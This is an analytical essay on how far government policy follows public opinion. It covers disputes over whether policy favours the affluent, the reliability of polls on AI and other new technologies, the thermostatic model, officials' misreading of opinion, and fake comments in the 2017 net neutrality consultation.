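
The results for the middle-income group vary more with the correction used. Enns reports in the article's supplement that separate baselines raise the group's coefficient from −0.01 to 0.25, which is not statistically significant. Discarding unmatched proposals raises it to 0.66, but leaves only 166 of the 322 proposals.

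Other researchers had applied the filter to other groups. Using Gilens's data, Kopkin and Roberts (2023) found almost no relationship between women's preferences and policy, and Mathisen (2024) found a negative one. With separate baselines, Enns finds a positive and significant relationship in both cases. He also shows that researchers using the filter would conclude that federal policy ignored Democrats and independents for two decades.

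### The data cannot show equal influence either

Enns firmly rejects both Gilens's conclusion and the conclusion that officials respond equally to rich and poor.

The invented table shows why, because three different kinds of officials could have produced it. Officials who followed only the affluent would produce it, since each proposal's chance of adoption equals its support among the affluent. Officials who averaged the two groups' support would produce the same table if something else raised the chances of A and B by 10 points and lowered those of C and D by 10. So would officials who followed only the poor, if something else raised and lowered those chances by 20 points.

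Enns ran simulations of all three cases, removing Simpson's paradox each time by matching the spread of support.

| Influence built into the simulation | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.164 each) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent (0.33) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor (0.33) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are practically the same whichever group has the influence. The groups' preferences correlate at about 0.6 even on proposals with a preference gap, so each group's preferences act as a proxy for the other's. The corrected coefficient of 0.33 for the poor therefore shows that Gilens's near-zero result was not evidence that officials ignore the poor, but it does not prove that officials listen to them.

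The model in *Testing Theories of American Politics* avoids the filter by using all 1,779 proposals and estimating every group's influence at once, but it has a different weakness. Without an adjustment for survey error, it gives the middle-income group a coefficient of −0.93, as if officials did the opposite of what that group wanted. Gilens and Page call this implausible. They adjust for errors that the groups share, such as the effect of a slanted question on everyone who answers it. Gilens estimated the size of these errors from 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters asked within the same year.

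Enns argues that this estimate is too large, because some of the differences between similar questions come from chance or from real changes of mind. He reran Gilens's three-group version of the model with 3,744 combinations of smaller values. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle had a significant positive influence. Another 44 percent gave the kind of negative result Gilens considers implausible, and the remaining 44 percent gave neither. Adjusting Gilens and Page's model for random error instead of shared error reverses the result, with 0.98 for the middle and −0.18 for the affluent. The adjustment for random error is not necessarily better, but the finding is weak evidence if it reverses depending on which adjustment is used.

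Better evidence on unequal influence probably has to come from other kinds of data. Enns cites Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), who compared California legislators' votes on 77 policy issues with how the richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer areas were less well represented. Comparing votes on the same proposals avoids many of the problems of survey questions, but the study covers only one state, and ballot measures are not typical legislation.

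### What the higher baseline means

Even after the reanalysis, proposals that the affluent like better than the poor do are more likely to be adopted. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this wasn't close to what people had always taken Gilens to mean.

Enns doubts that the statistical model's results show an advantage for the affluent. Seventeen percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The same share of the affluent, but 30 percent of the poor, supported a 1989 proposal to raise the defence budget. The model gives the Medicare cut the better chance of passing. That hardly seems to benefit the affluent, 83 percent of whom did not support the cut.

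The same comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that officials simply follow the affluent. If they did, two proposals with equal support among the affluent would have equal chances, whatever the poor thought. Officials are unlikely to favour proposals because the poor dislike them, so there is probably another explanation. Enns takes up Robert Erikson's suggestion that proposals the poor like better face a harder political environment, which includes organised interests, the very rich and politicians' own convictions.

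Gelman's point still has some force. The poor liked some proposals more than the affluent did, including college grants and extra money for Medicare, and proposals of that kind are less likely to be adopted than others with the same level of support. This disadvantages the people who want them most, even if officials never consulted the opinions of the affluent.

Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the article, but neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply to it.

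### The public beside organised interests

The influence of organised interests is easier to separate from the public's than one income group's influence is from another's, because interest groups' positions are almost unrelated to public opinion. The coefficient for interest groups stayed positive and significant in every version of Gilens and Page's model that Enns tried.

Enns therefore dropped the income groups and estimated the influence of the public as a whole alongside that of business and mass-based groups. The coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for mass-based groups. All three are statistically significant, but the difference between the public and business is not. Each coefficient corresponds to a move from a measure's lowest value in the data to its highest, so the ranking depends partly on how widely each measure ranges.

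This model does not settle the argument with Gilens, because the opinion of the whole public correlates at 0.95 with that of the affluent. The public would therefore appear influential even if officials followed only the affluent. The model does suggest that business lobbying does not cancel the link between opinion and policy. It also confirms that organised interests independently influence policy, a point on which Enns, Gilens and Page agree.

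A different method gives a more modest estimate of the effect of resources. Gilens and Page describe a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues of 98 issues on which interest groups had lobbied Congress. The side with more money, members and other resources did only somewhat better. Both sides may attract resources on a closely fought issue, in which case much of the spending cancels out.

### Unequal responsiveness in Europe

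Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to the Netherlands (Schakel, 2021) and Norway (Mathisen, 2022) found that policy there, as in the United States, responded far more to the affluent than to people with lower incomes. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer reached a similar conclusion for Germany. Scholars often blame unequal representation in the United States on the cost of its election campaigns, but campaigns are much cheaper in Europe.

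If these results are right, campaign money cannot be the main cause of the gap. It might come instead from who votes, who joins parties, or most legislators being well-off graduates. But the same method finds the gap in very different political systems, so the gap may be partly an artefact of the method.

Enns names the Dutch and Norwegian studies among those that rely on preference gaps, but he reanalysed only American data, so he has not shown that their findings are wrong. Simpson's paradox would distort those findings only if, as in the United States, proposals that the affluent like better start from a higher baseline. Researchers could check this by giving the two kinds of proposal separate baselines, as Enns did.

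Other European studies leave all the proposals in and use the size of the gap to predict policy. Enns objects to this too, because

B × (affluent support − poor support) = B × affluent support − B × poor support

The two groups have equal and opposite effects in the equation by construction. A positive B therefore shows that proposals do better when the affluent like them more than the poor do, but not that officials ignore the poor.

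Not all European studies find that policy favours the affluent. Elkjær and Iversen (2020) studied redistribution in rich democracies and found that policy followed the interests of the middle class. That might reflect the focus on redistribution, since the middle class has a large stake in pensions and health care and enough votes to defend them. The evidence for unequal responsiveness in Europe is suggestive, and it is weakest for the claim that people below the top income groups have no influence.

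### The very rich and the agenda

None of these studies measures the influence of the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Such households do not finance election campaigns, and they have little in common with the owners of companies that do, as AI companies have recently.

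Gilens and Page argued that the views of the affluent could stand in for those of the wealthy. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but only at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Gilens and Page reasoned that if the affluent are an imperfect substitute, the wealthy must have even more influence than estimated.

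Enns used a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 questions, their views correlated at 0.67 with those of the general public. If the views of the affluent and the middle correlate at 0.94, those of the affluent and the very rich can correlate at no more than about 0.88, so the affluent must resemble the middle more than they resemble the very rich. That limit is approximate because the correlations come from different surveys with different questions. The comparison still seriously weakens the inference from "policy follows the 90th percentile" to "the rich rule". It doesn't show that the rich don't rule, and Enns thinks they may well have outsized influence.

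Control of the agenda is even harder to measure. Gilens and Page say their data capture some of it, since many of the 1,779 proposals never got serious consideration in Congress, and they count a proposal that officials refuse to discuss as one that failed. But the data include only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. Few of these are narrow tax breaks or subsidies for one or two firms, and few involve what political scientists call quiet politics, the policymaking that the public does not follow. If a wealthy donor or an industry keeps an idea from ever becoming a proposal, no pollster asks about it, and that influence does not appear in the data.

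## What the public wants on new technologies

A government can follow public opinion on a technology only if the public has an opinion. Pollsters can nearly always get an answer, but few people have thought much about gene editing or licences for AI models, and some respondents make up an answer on the spot. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about how often this happens. Their evidence comes mostly from familiar political issues, so made-up answers are probably more common in polls about unfamiliar technologies.

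### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin each time. Converse concluded that many of the answers were "nonattitudes", given by people with no real opinion on the question.

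The timing of the changes supported this. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers in the third interview would have resembled those in the second more than those in the first. In fact, the first interview predicted the third as well as the second did. Converse argued that this pattern would arise if some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

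s + (1 − s)/2

because half of the guessers match their earlier answer by luck. For this to equal 13 in 20, s must be 0.3, so 30 percent would have an opinion and 70 percent would be guessing.

This explanation almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Fewer than 20 percent of people had a stable opinion on it. The explanation fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. Answers were much more stable among people who had shown concern about an issue without prompting. Converse called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public", and thought they would be the ones to write letters or change their votes over it. Even a neglected technology may have a small issue public.

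Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Suppose someone firmly believes that doctors should use gene editing to cure fatal diseases but not to make children taller. If a pollster asks whether the government should allow gene editing, this person could say yes one year and no the next without changing their mind. Achen estimated that vague questions and answer categories accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data. If that is right, the public has opinions and pollsters need better questions to find them.

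In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people have no finished opinion on most issues. They have a mix of considerations, or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer using whichever ones come to mind. Someone may think of medical research when a pollster asks about AI on Monday, and of layoffs when another asks on Tuesday. Zaller and Feldman therefore rejected both the view that survey answers are random and the view that they reveal a person's one true opinion.

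In a 1980 survey that Zaller and Feldman used, only about half of Americans gave the same answer when asked twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia or the level of government services. About 30 percent would have done so by chance. On Russia, only about 13 percent switched between wanting more cooperation and wanting a tougher line, and all the other changes involved the middle position or "unsure". Such answers are a poor guide to what any one person thinks, but they give a rough idea of which way people lean.

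Zaller and Feldman also describe a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure rose to 73 percent when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made people think about fairness. Such effects also occur among well-informed people, so nonattitudes alone cannot explain them.

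### How the question changes the answer

Offering a "don't know" option removes some made-up answers. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

Most Americans want AI to be managed carefully, but many don't say who should do it. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) report a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, 82 percent of whom agreed that AI or robots need careful management. But about one in five answered "don't know" when asked how confident they were in less familiar organisations that might manage AI. In another survey that year, half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Zhang and Dafoe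 also found that 41 percent were confident that "tech companies" would manage AI in the public's interest, but people had less confidence in each of the big companies the survey named.

The British public looks divided about AI in one 2023 poll and undecided in another. In the first, 48 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 38 percent thought the opposite. In the second, 58 percent thought its impact would be neutral. The difference may come largely from whether the question offered a middle answer. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) report both polls in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and warn that small changes in terminology can produce very different results. Responses to questions about automation can also vary greatly with the time period specified, such as five years or a lifetime.

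Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a question give stronger evidence than comparisons between polls. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. Knowledge does not seem to protect people from framing, perhaps because it gives them more considerations that a question can bring to mind.

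Balanced information can also push people in opposite directions. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues gave some Americans a short account of the possible benefits and risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. People who read it divided according to their wider values, unlike people who received no information. Most participants had known little about nanotechnology beforehand, so a poll taken before a public debate might be a poor guide to opinion afterwards.

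Public support also depends on whether a poll question mentions trade-offs. Hansen (1998) found that Americans were less keen on extra public spending when the question said it would require higher taxes, cuts elsewhere or borrowing. Support for stricter rules on a technology would probably also fall if the question mentioned higher prices or slower medical research. A law based on a poll that omits such trade-offs may be less popular than the poll suggested.

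### What "more regulation" means

People who tell a pollster that they want more regulation are stating a relative preference, which leaves open how much regulation they want.

Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0 for no rules to 100 for a complete ban, and current law is at 10. One person wants basic safety tests, at 20, another wants a licensing system, at 50, and a third wants a ban. All three tell a pollster that they want more regulation, so support appears unanimous. If the government then introduces licensing, the second person is satisfied, but the first now wants less regulation and the third still wants more.

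The thermostatic model, which Wlezien developed, describes how relative preferences change as policy does:

R = P* − P

R, the public's relative preference, is the difference between P*, the level of policy it wants, and P, the level it has. If the public wants 60 and has 40, demand for more policy is 20. If the government then raises policy to 55, demand falls to 5, even though the public still wants 60. The model is called thermostatic because a thermostat keeps the heat on until a room reaches the right temperature.

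Demand fell from 20 to 5 because the new law brought people closer to what they want, though someone who saw only the polls might take the fall as a backlash against the law. Demand can also rise while the law stays the same, for example if an accident makes people want stricter rules.

### Where the thermostat works

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested the model on US federal spending. Surveys had asked Americans nearly every year since 1973 whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount in various areas. Wlezien measured demand by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little".

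Wlezien had to estimate P*, the public's preferred level of spending, indirectly because nobody had asked people how many dollars they wanted to spend. For defence, he used the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it. When Congress approved more money for defence, public demand for further defence spending fell. The same happened across a set of five social programmes, including health, education and the environment.

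This is surprising if Converse was even partly right about how little people know. In the Niskanen Center interview *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien's co-author Stuart Soroka called it a mystery that an ill-informed public could respond so sensibly to policy. Part of the explanation may be that random answers cancel out. Suppose 700 people in a poll of 1,000 are guessing, and they split evenly between "more" and "less". The other 300 follow the issue, and after a new law the share of them who want more falls from 80 to 40 percent. The poll then shows a fall from 59 to 47 percent. The direction is right, but the drop is only 12 points, compared with 40 among people who follow the issue.

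People may also need to know very little about policy to respond to it. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, argue that Americans mostly infer policy from which party holds the presidency. Suppose a third of people want more government than either party would provide, a third want less than either would, and a third want an amount in between. When the party of bigger government holds the presidency, only the first third want more. When the other party wins it, the middle third do too, so the share doubles to two-thirds even though no one has changed their mind about how much government they want.

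If Coggins and colleagues are right, the thermostatic model, which predicts that opinion moves away from the president's side, should hold only on issues where the parties regularly disagree. They built 66 series tracking US opinion on particular issues and calculated how far opinion moved each year toward the president's party (a positive score) or away from it (a negative score).

| Issue | Average yearly movement, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
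|---|---|---|
| Taxation | −0.69 | Yes |
| Health | −0.48 | Yes |
| Regulating business | −0.41 | Yes |
| Environment | −0.38 | No |
| NASA spending | +0.89 | No |
| Science and technology | +1.52 | Borderline |

Of 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, 20 had negative scores, about half of them statistically significant. On ten issues without a lasting party divide, only four scores were negative and none was significant. This group included NASA and science and technology, which had the two largest positive scores.

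The result of 20 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 21 series are not independent tests. Some overlap, such as health and health care reform, and opinion on many issues moves together. Coggins and colleagues also tracked who was president rather than policy itself, so their results show that the public reacts against the party in power, but not that it notices what the government does. Wlezien's spending data are better evidence for that.

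The thermostatic model fails in a different way on equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people. Support for equality rose by about four to seven percentage points a decade, largely regardless of which party governed. People's underlying wishes changed, which Coggins and colleagues attribute to social movements, major events and younger generations replacing older ones. Equal rights are plainly important to the public, so an issue's importance is not enough to make the model work, contrary to what Soroka and Wlezien had argued.

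Researchers have also applied the model outside the United States and to subjects other than spending. *Public opinion and immigration policy across Western Europe (1980–2017)* covers 13 countries and describes an "immigration thermostat", in which public demand responds to changes in immigration policy. Other researchers have argued that support for democracy rises when democracy erodes and falls when it deepens. Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change*, question whether that finding reflects real changes in support or the researchers' analytical choices.

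### A technology with almost no policy

When a technology is new, P is close to zero, so R is nearly equal to P*. Polls still don't measure P*, because they count the people who want more regulation without measuring how much more they want. If there are no rules, everyone who wants any rules will ask for more. The model therefore predicts large majorities for regulating a new technology even if most people want only light rules.

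The model also predicts that these majorities will shrink as governments pass laws. Suppose people's preferred levels of strictness are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone wants more regulation when there is none, about 70 percent want more when the law reaches 30, and about 40 percent want more when it reaches 60. Politicians therefore may not be able to count on supporters of a first law to back a second.

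That prediction depends on people noticing the new law, which they may not do if it is technical and the parties agree on it. The results for NASA and science policy suggest that demand could then stay high whatever the government does, so officials could learn little from it about whether they have done enough. If the parties take opposite sides on a technology, demand is more likely to respond as the thermostatic model predicts, though people may be reacting more to the party in power than to the rules.

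New technologies also differ from defence budgets in that what the government regulates keeps changing. A law may cover most uses of a technology when it passes and only a few of them five years later. In the model, P has then fallen even though no law was repealed, and demand for regulation should rise again if people notice.

### Whether leaders create the opinion they follow

If many people have no settled view of a technology, leaders could supply one and then cite it as public demand. Good experimental evidence shows that politicians can change opinions. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017), US state legislators sent constituents letters with randomly chosen content. Voters often adopted the position in the letter, even when the legislator gave little justification for it.

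But where the thermostatic model holds, demand falls after the government acts, so any persuasion must be weaker than the public's opposite reaction.

Party cues, or what people infer from a party's position, can matter a great deal without contradicting this. Coggins and colleagues give the example of President Obama's health care law. Its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from a conservative think tank, and the overall plan resembled one that a Republican governor had put forward in Massachusetts. The public still saw the law as very liberal because a Democratic president had proposed it and almost all of its votes came from Democrats. The cue changed people's estimate of the policy they had (P), but not necessarily the policy they wanted (P*).

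The evidence against the idea that leaders persuade the public comes mainly from issues such as defence and taxes, which Americans have argued about for decades. It applies less well to a technology that most people first heard of last year. On science and technology, opinion tended to move towards the president's side, as it would if presidents were persuading the public, although the result could easily be chance. The claim that leaders create the opinion they follow is therefore weak for long-running party disputes but more plausible for new technologies.

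### What shapes attitudes to technological risk

Even people who know little about a technology may react to it in predictable ways. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), found that two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of how the public saw different hazards. Dread was highest for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, and unfamiliarity was highest for those that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

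Trust matters too, because few people can check a technology's safety for themselves. Zhang and Dafoe review research showing that people who trust scientists and regulators are more accepting of genetically modified food, and that people who distrust business leaders in nanotechnology see it as riskier. In their own survey, however, trust in the organisations that develop AI did not predict whether people supported developing it.

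Trust may have a clearer effect on whether people want regulation. Using a 2023 national US survey, Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. Regulation transfers decisions from companies to the government, so support for it probably depends on which of the two people trust more. Surveys that measure only general trust would not show this.

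Wider values also shape attitudes. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults about AI in general and six uses of it, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. They measured individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (support for greater equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. All four were important drivers of attitudes to AI. The survey could not test the statistical model's assumption that values shape views of AI and not the reverse, though this assumption is reasonable for a technology that most people had thought little about in 2021.

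People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but that expectation had no similar effect on their support for governing it. So as a technology becomes more useful, people may adopt it enthusiastically and still want the government to control it. Officials and companies could be wrong to take heavy use as a sign that the public no longer wants rules.

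## How officials learn what the public wants

Even when the public has a settled view, officials have to find out what it is. National polls are common on prominent issues, but nobody regularly polls individual districts. Most of the American state politicians surveyed in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) said they had taken no polls, so they have to judge opinion from the people they happen to hear from.

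### Letters, meetings and lobbyists

Members of the US Congress leave much of the work of learning what the public wants to their staff. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior aides in August 2016 and interviewed 18 of them the following year. The aides' offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sort the messages by issue and count how many people are for or against a bill. Aides often include the count in their advice on how to vote. They also learn from town hall meetings, social media, local news and community leaders.

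More than 80 percent of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. About half of the Democratic aides said the same of information from unions, compared with 7 percent of the Republican aides. For information from party leaders, the figures were 55 percent of Democratic aides and 21 percent of Republican aides.

A count of messages is a poor substitute for a poll because the people who write in are not typical. In a large 2008 survey that Broockman and Skovron cite, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. At that rate, Republicans would send 58 percent of the messages in an evenly divided district if everyone who wrote did so once. Surveys from 1980 to 1992 don't show this gap, so the gap could close or reverse. Gun owners are nearly twice as likely as the general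 public to contact officials, and members of the National Rifle Association are nearly four times as likely.

Organised interests can also produce letters. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent when they were ordinary constituents and 29 percent when they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group. Each version went to 17 to 36 aides, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A company's employees are no more typical of a district than other letter writers, and a technology firm can easily ask its staff to write.

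The evidence on donors is weaker. The researchers gave half the aides a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and asked how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The first half averaged 2.84 items and the second 3.30, which suggests that about 45 percent of aides would have picked the extra item. But the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly everyone. The answers also don't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since a donor may have had a good argument too.

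### How accurate officials are

Researchers test how well officials know public opinion by asking them what share of their constituents support a policy, then comparing the guesses with survey data. Broockman and Skovron did this with 3,765 surveys of state politicians and candidates in 2012 and 2014. About one in five of those they invited in 2014 replied. The table gives some of the 2014 results, with errors in percentage points.

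| Policy | Public support in the average district | Politicians' average guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Letting police question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |

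Broockman and Skovron found that politicians of both parties mostly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and that Republicans made larger errors. The errors were about as large in competitive districts, and they stayed about as large when the researchers compared the politicians' estimates with the views of constituents who actually voted. Candidates from opposite parties also gave different estimates of opinion in the same district, so faulty survey data cannot explain the whole pattern.

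Politicians guessed higher levels of support for a policy in districts where more people supported it, but on average they underestimated support for liberal policies and overestimated it for conservative ones. This is the "shifted" pattern from the first section, and it could help explain why state policy can respond strongly to opinion and still match the majority only half the time.

Some of the politicians' "errors" may arise because researchers treat poll answers as the public's true views. In 2016 voters in Maine rejected background checks for private gun sales, and voters in Nevada approved them by less than one percentage point. A politician who guesses that 48 percent support such checks may be wrong about the poll but fairly close to how people would vote after a campaign. This explanation is weaker for same-sex marriage, on which most people had firmer views.

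Congressional aides were no better at estimating public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked them to estimate their constituents' support for five policies, including limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Support for the limits ranged from 50 to 82 percent across districts, yet 78 percent of aides underestimated it. The researchers' district estimates could be off by about seven points, but 72 percent of aides gave guesses that differed from them by more than that. The guesses also bore little relation to the views of the aides' own party's voters on carbon limits, so the aides were not simply thinking of those voters.

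Only about one in ten of the invited aides took part, which is a reason for caution. The aides' errors also did not always lean conservative. Every Democratic aide underestimated public support for repealing President Obama's health care law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

Congressional aides who favoured a policy put public support for it 17 to 36 points higher than aides who opposed it. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and environmental groups also made larger errors in their estimates. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not tell whether business ties or conservative politics mattered more, because nearly all the business groups they asked about took conservative positions. Aides who had spent longer in Congress were no more accurate, and a close election made little consistent difference.

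Unelected officials also assume that the public agrees with them, as the political scientist Alexander Furnas explained in a Niskanen Center interview. Furnas and his colleagues found this tendency, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, in unelected elites. They did not find the general conservative bias that often appears in politicians' perceptions of public opinion. If regulators also assume agreement, those who consider a technology safe will tend to think the public is unworried about it.

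### Politicians and ordinary citizens compared

An error of 18 points is hard to judge without a benchmark. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues compared politicians' estimates with random guesses and with the guesses of ordinary citizens. They interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. The politicians outside Switzerland estimated national or regional opinion on eight current proposals, and 488 of them gave usable answers.

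The benchmark for random guessing depends on how divided the public is. If a share t of the public supports a proposal and someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, the average error is

(t² + (1 − t)²) / 2

A random guess between 0 and 100 percent misses the true level of public support by an average of 25 points when support is 50 percent and 41 points when it is 90 percent, so lopsided issues are harder to guess by luck.

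| | Average error, in percentage points | Proposals with the majority on the wrong side, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 17.6 | 2.3 |
| Citizens | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| Random guesses | 29 to 32, depending on the country | 4 |

Politicians know something about public opinion, but hardly more than the people they represent. They misjudged which side the majority was on 29 percent of the time, and 70 percent of these mistakes involved majorities of at least 60 percent. Walgrave and colleagues also asked the politicians, this time including Swiss politicians, about their own party's voters, and their estimates were similarly inaccurate.

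*Politicians’ Reading of Public Opinion and its Biases*, by Walgrave, Soontjens and Sevenans, describes a 2020 Belgian poll in which 54 percent of people said that politicians and parties were not aware of what citizens want.

Whether these mistakes affect policy depends on whether politicians make the same ones. If each member of a 101-seat legislature were wrong 29 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority would almost never be wrong at once. But politicians hear from the same kinds of people and the same organised groups, so many of them will be wrong in the same direction, as the American evidence suggests, and their errors will not cancel out.

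### Telling legislators what their constituents think

If officials misread the public because they lack information, giving them poll results should help. Two sets of field experiments have tested this on American legislators, with different results.

Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than those who did not.

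In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) ran two experiments with 2,346 sitting legislators. They offered legislators access to an online dashboard of constituents' opinions, drawn from a large 2016 survey. According to a summary on the political science site PoliSciData, 11 percent looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

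Delivery probably explains part of the difference. New Mexico's legislators received the results, while the legislators in Kalla and Porter's study had to look them up. If seeing a poll changed the votes of 30 percent of the legislators who read it, but only 11 percent read it, about 3 percent of all votes would change. Few experiments could detect an effect that small.

Low take-up can't explain why the legislators who did look learned nothing. One reason may be that Kalla and Porter were trying to correct beliefs about prominent issues, on which legislators had probably formed an impression over years of meetings and letters. The New Mexico survey dealt with particular proposals shortly before a vote, when few legislators would have had any other measure of local opinion. Kalla and Porter also measured beliefs rather than votes, and a legislator can follow a poll when voting but be unable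 to recall the figure a month later.

The New Mexico result comes from one session in one state, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Coppock (*Information Spillovers*, 2014) points out that the original analysis did not allow for legislators sharing the survey results with colleagues. If legislators who were not given the results learned them from colleagues and voted accordingly, the comparison would understate the effect.

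I think the two results are compatible because information changes votes when legislators receive it without asking, when it concerns a decision they are about to make, and when it tells them something they didn't know. Broockman and Skovron cite other field experiments in which even a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. Poll results on a bill about a new technology would often meet these conditions. But the less familiar the technology, the more of the poll's answers will be nonattitudes, so legislators might be responding to a number that reflects few real opinions.

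### What politicians do with polls

Unlike state legislators, presidents and party leaders can afford as many polls as they like. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, Jacobs and Shapiro (2000) studied how such leaders used polls, chiefly in the fight over President Clinton's health care plan in 1993 and 1994. The White House decided the plan's main features on grounds other than polling, including Clinton's own views, and then used polls and focus groups to find the words and arguments most likely to win the public over. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk" and found that the plan's Republican opponents did it too.

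A government that polls constantly is not necessarily responsive. Politicians' use of polling also makes polls harder to treat as evidence of public demand. As the previous section showed, small changes in wording can greatly change the answers, so a politician with a pollster can find the wording that gets the most support, use it in speeches, and then cite the result.

The evidence for crafted talk comes mostly from a few cases in one decade, and crafted talk did not get Clinton's plan through Congress. Politicians who take no polls can't use them this way. Other research that Broockman and Skovron cite, some of it by Jacobs and Shapiro themselves, shows that politicians pay close attention to opinion data when they have it. They could be using the data to choose their words or to follow the public, as the New Mexico legislators apparently did. Whether officials have reason to follow a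 poll instead of working around it depends partly on what they expect at the next election.

### Public consultations and net neutrality

Agencies write many of the rules on technology. In the United States, a 1946 law requires them to publish most proposed rules and let anyone comment before the rules take effect. An agency must consider the comments, but it doesn't have to do what most commenters want.

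The largest test of this system on a technology question came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC received about 22 million comments.

New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the public comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about repealing net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. One college student submitted 7.7 million against repeal, using software that made up names and addresses. The investigation also found about half a million fake letters to Congress, which would have been counted in the kind of tallies congressional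 aides use to judge opinion.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed a sample of voters on the proposed repeal of net neutrality rules, after giving them a briefing with arguments from both sides. Eighty-three percent opposed repeal, including three-quarters of Republicans. The FCC repealed the rules on 14 December 2017, two days after the survey came out, in a 3–2 party-line vote.

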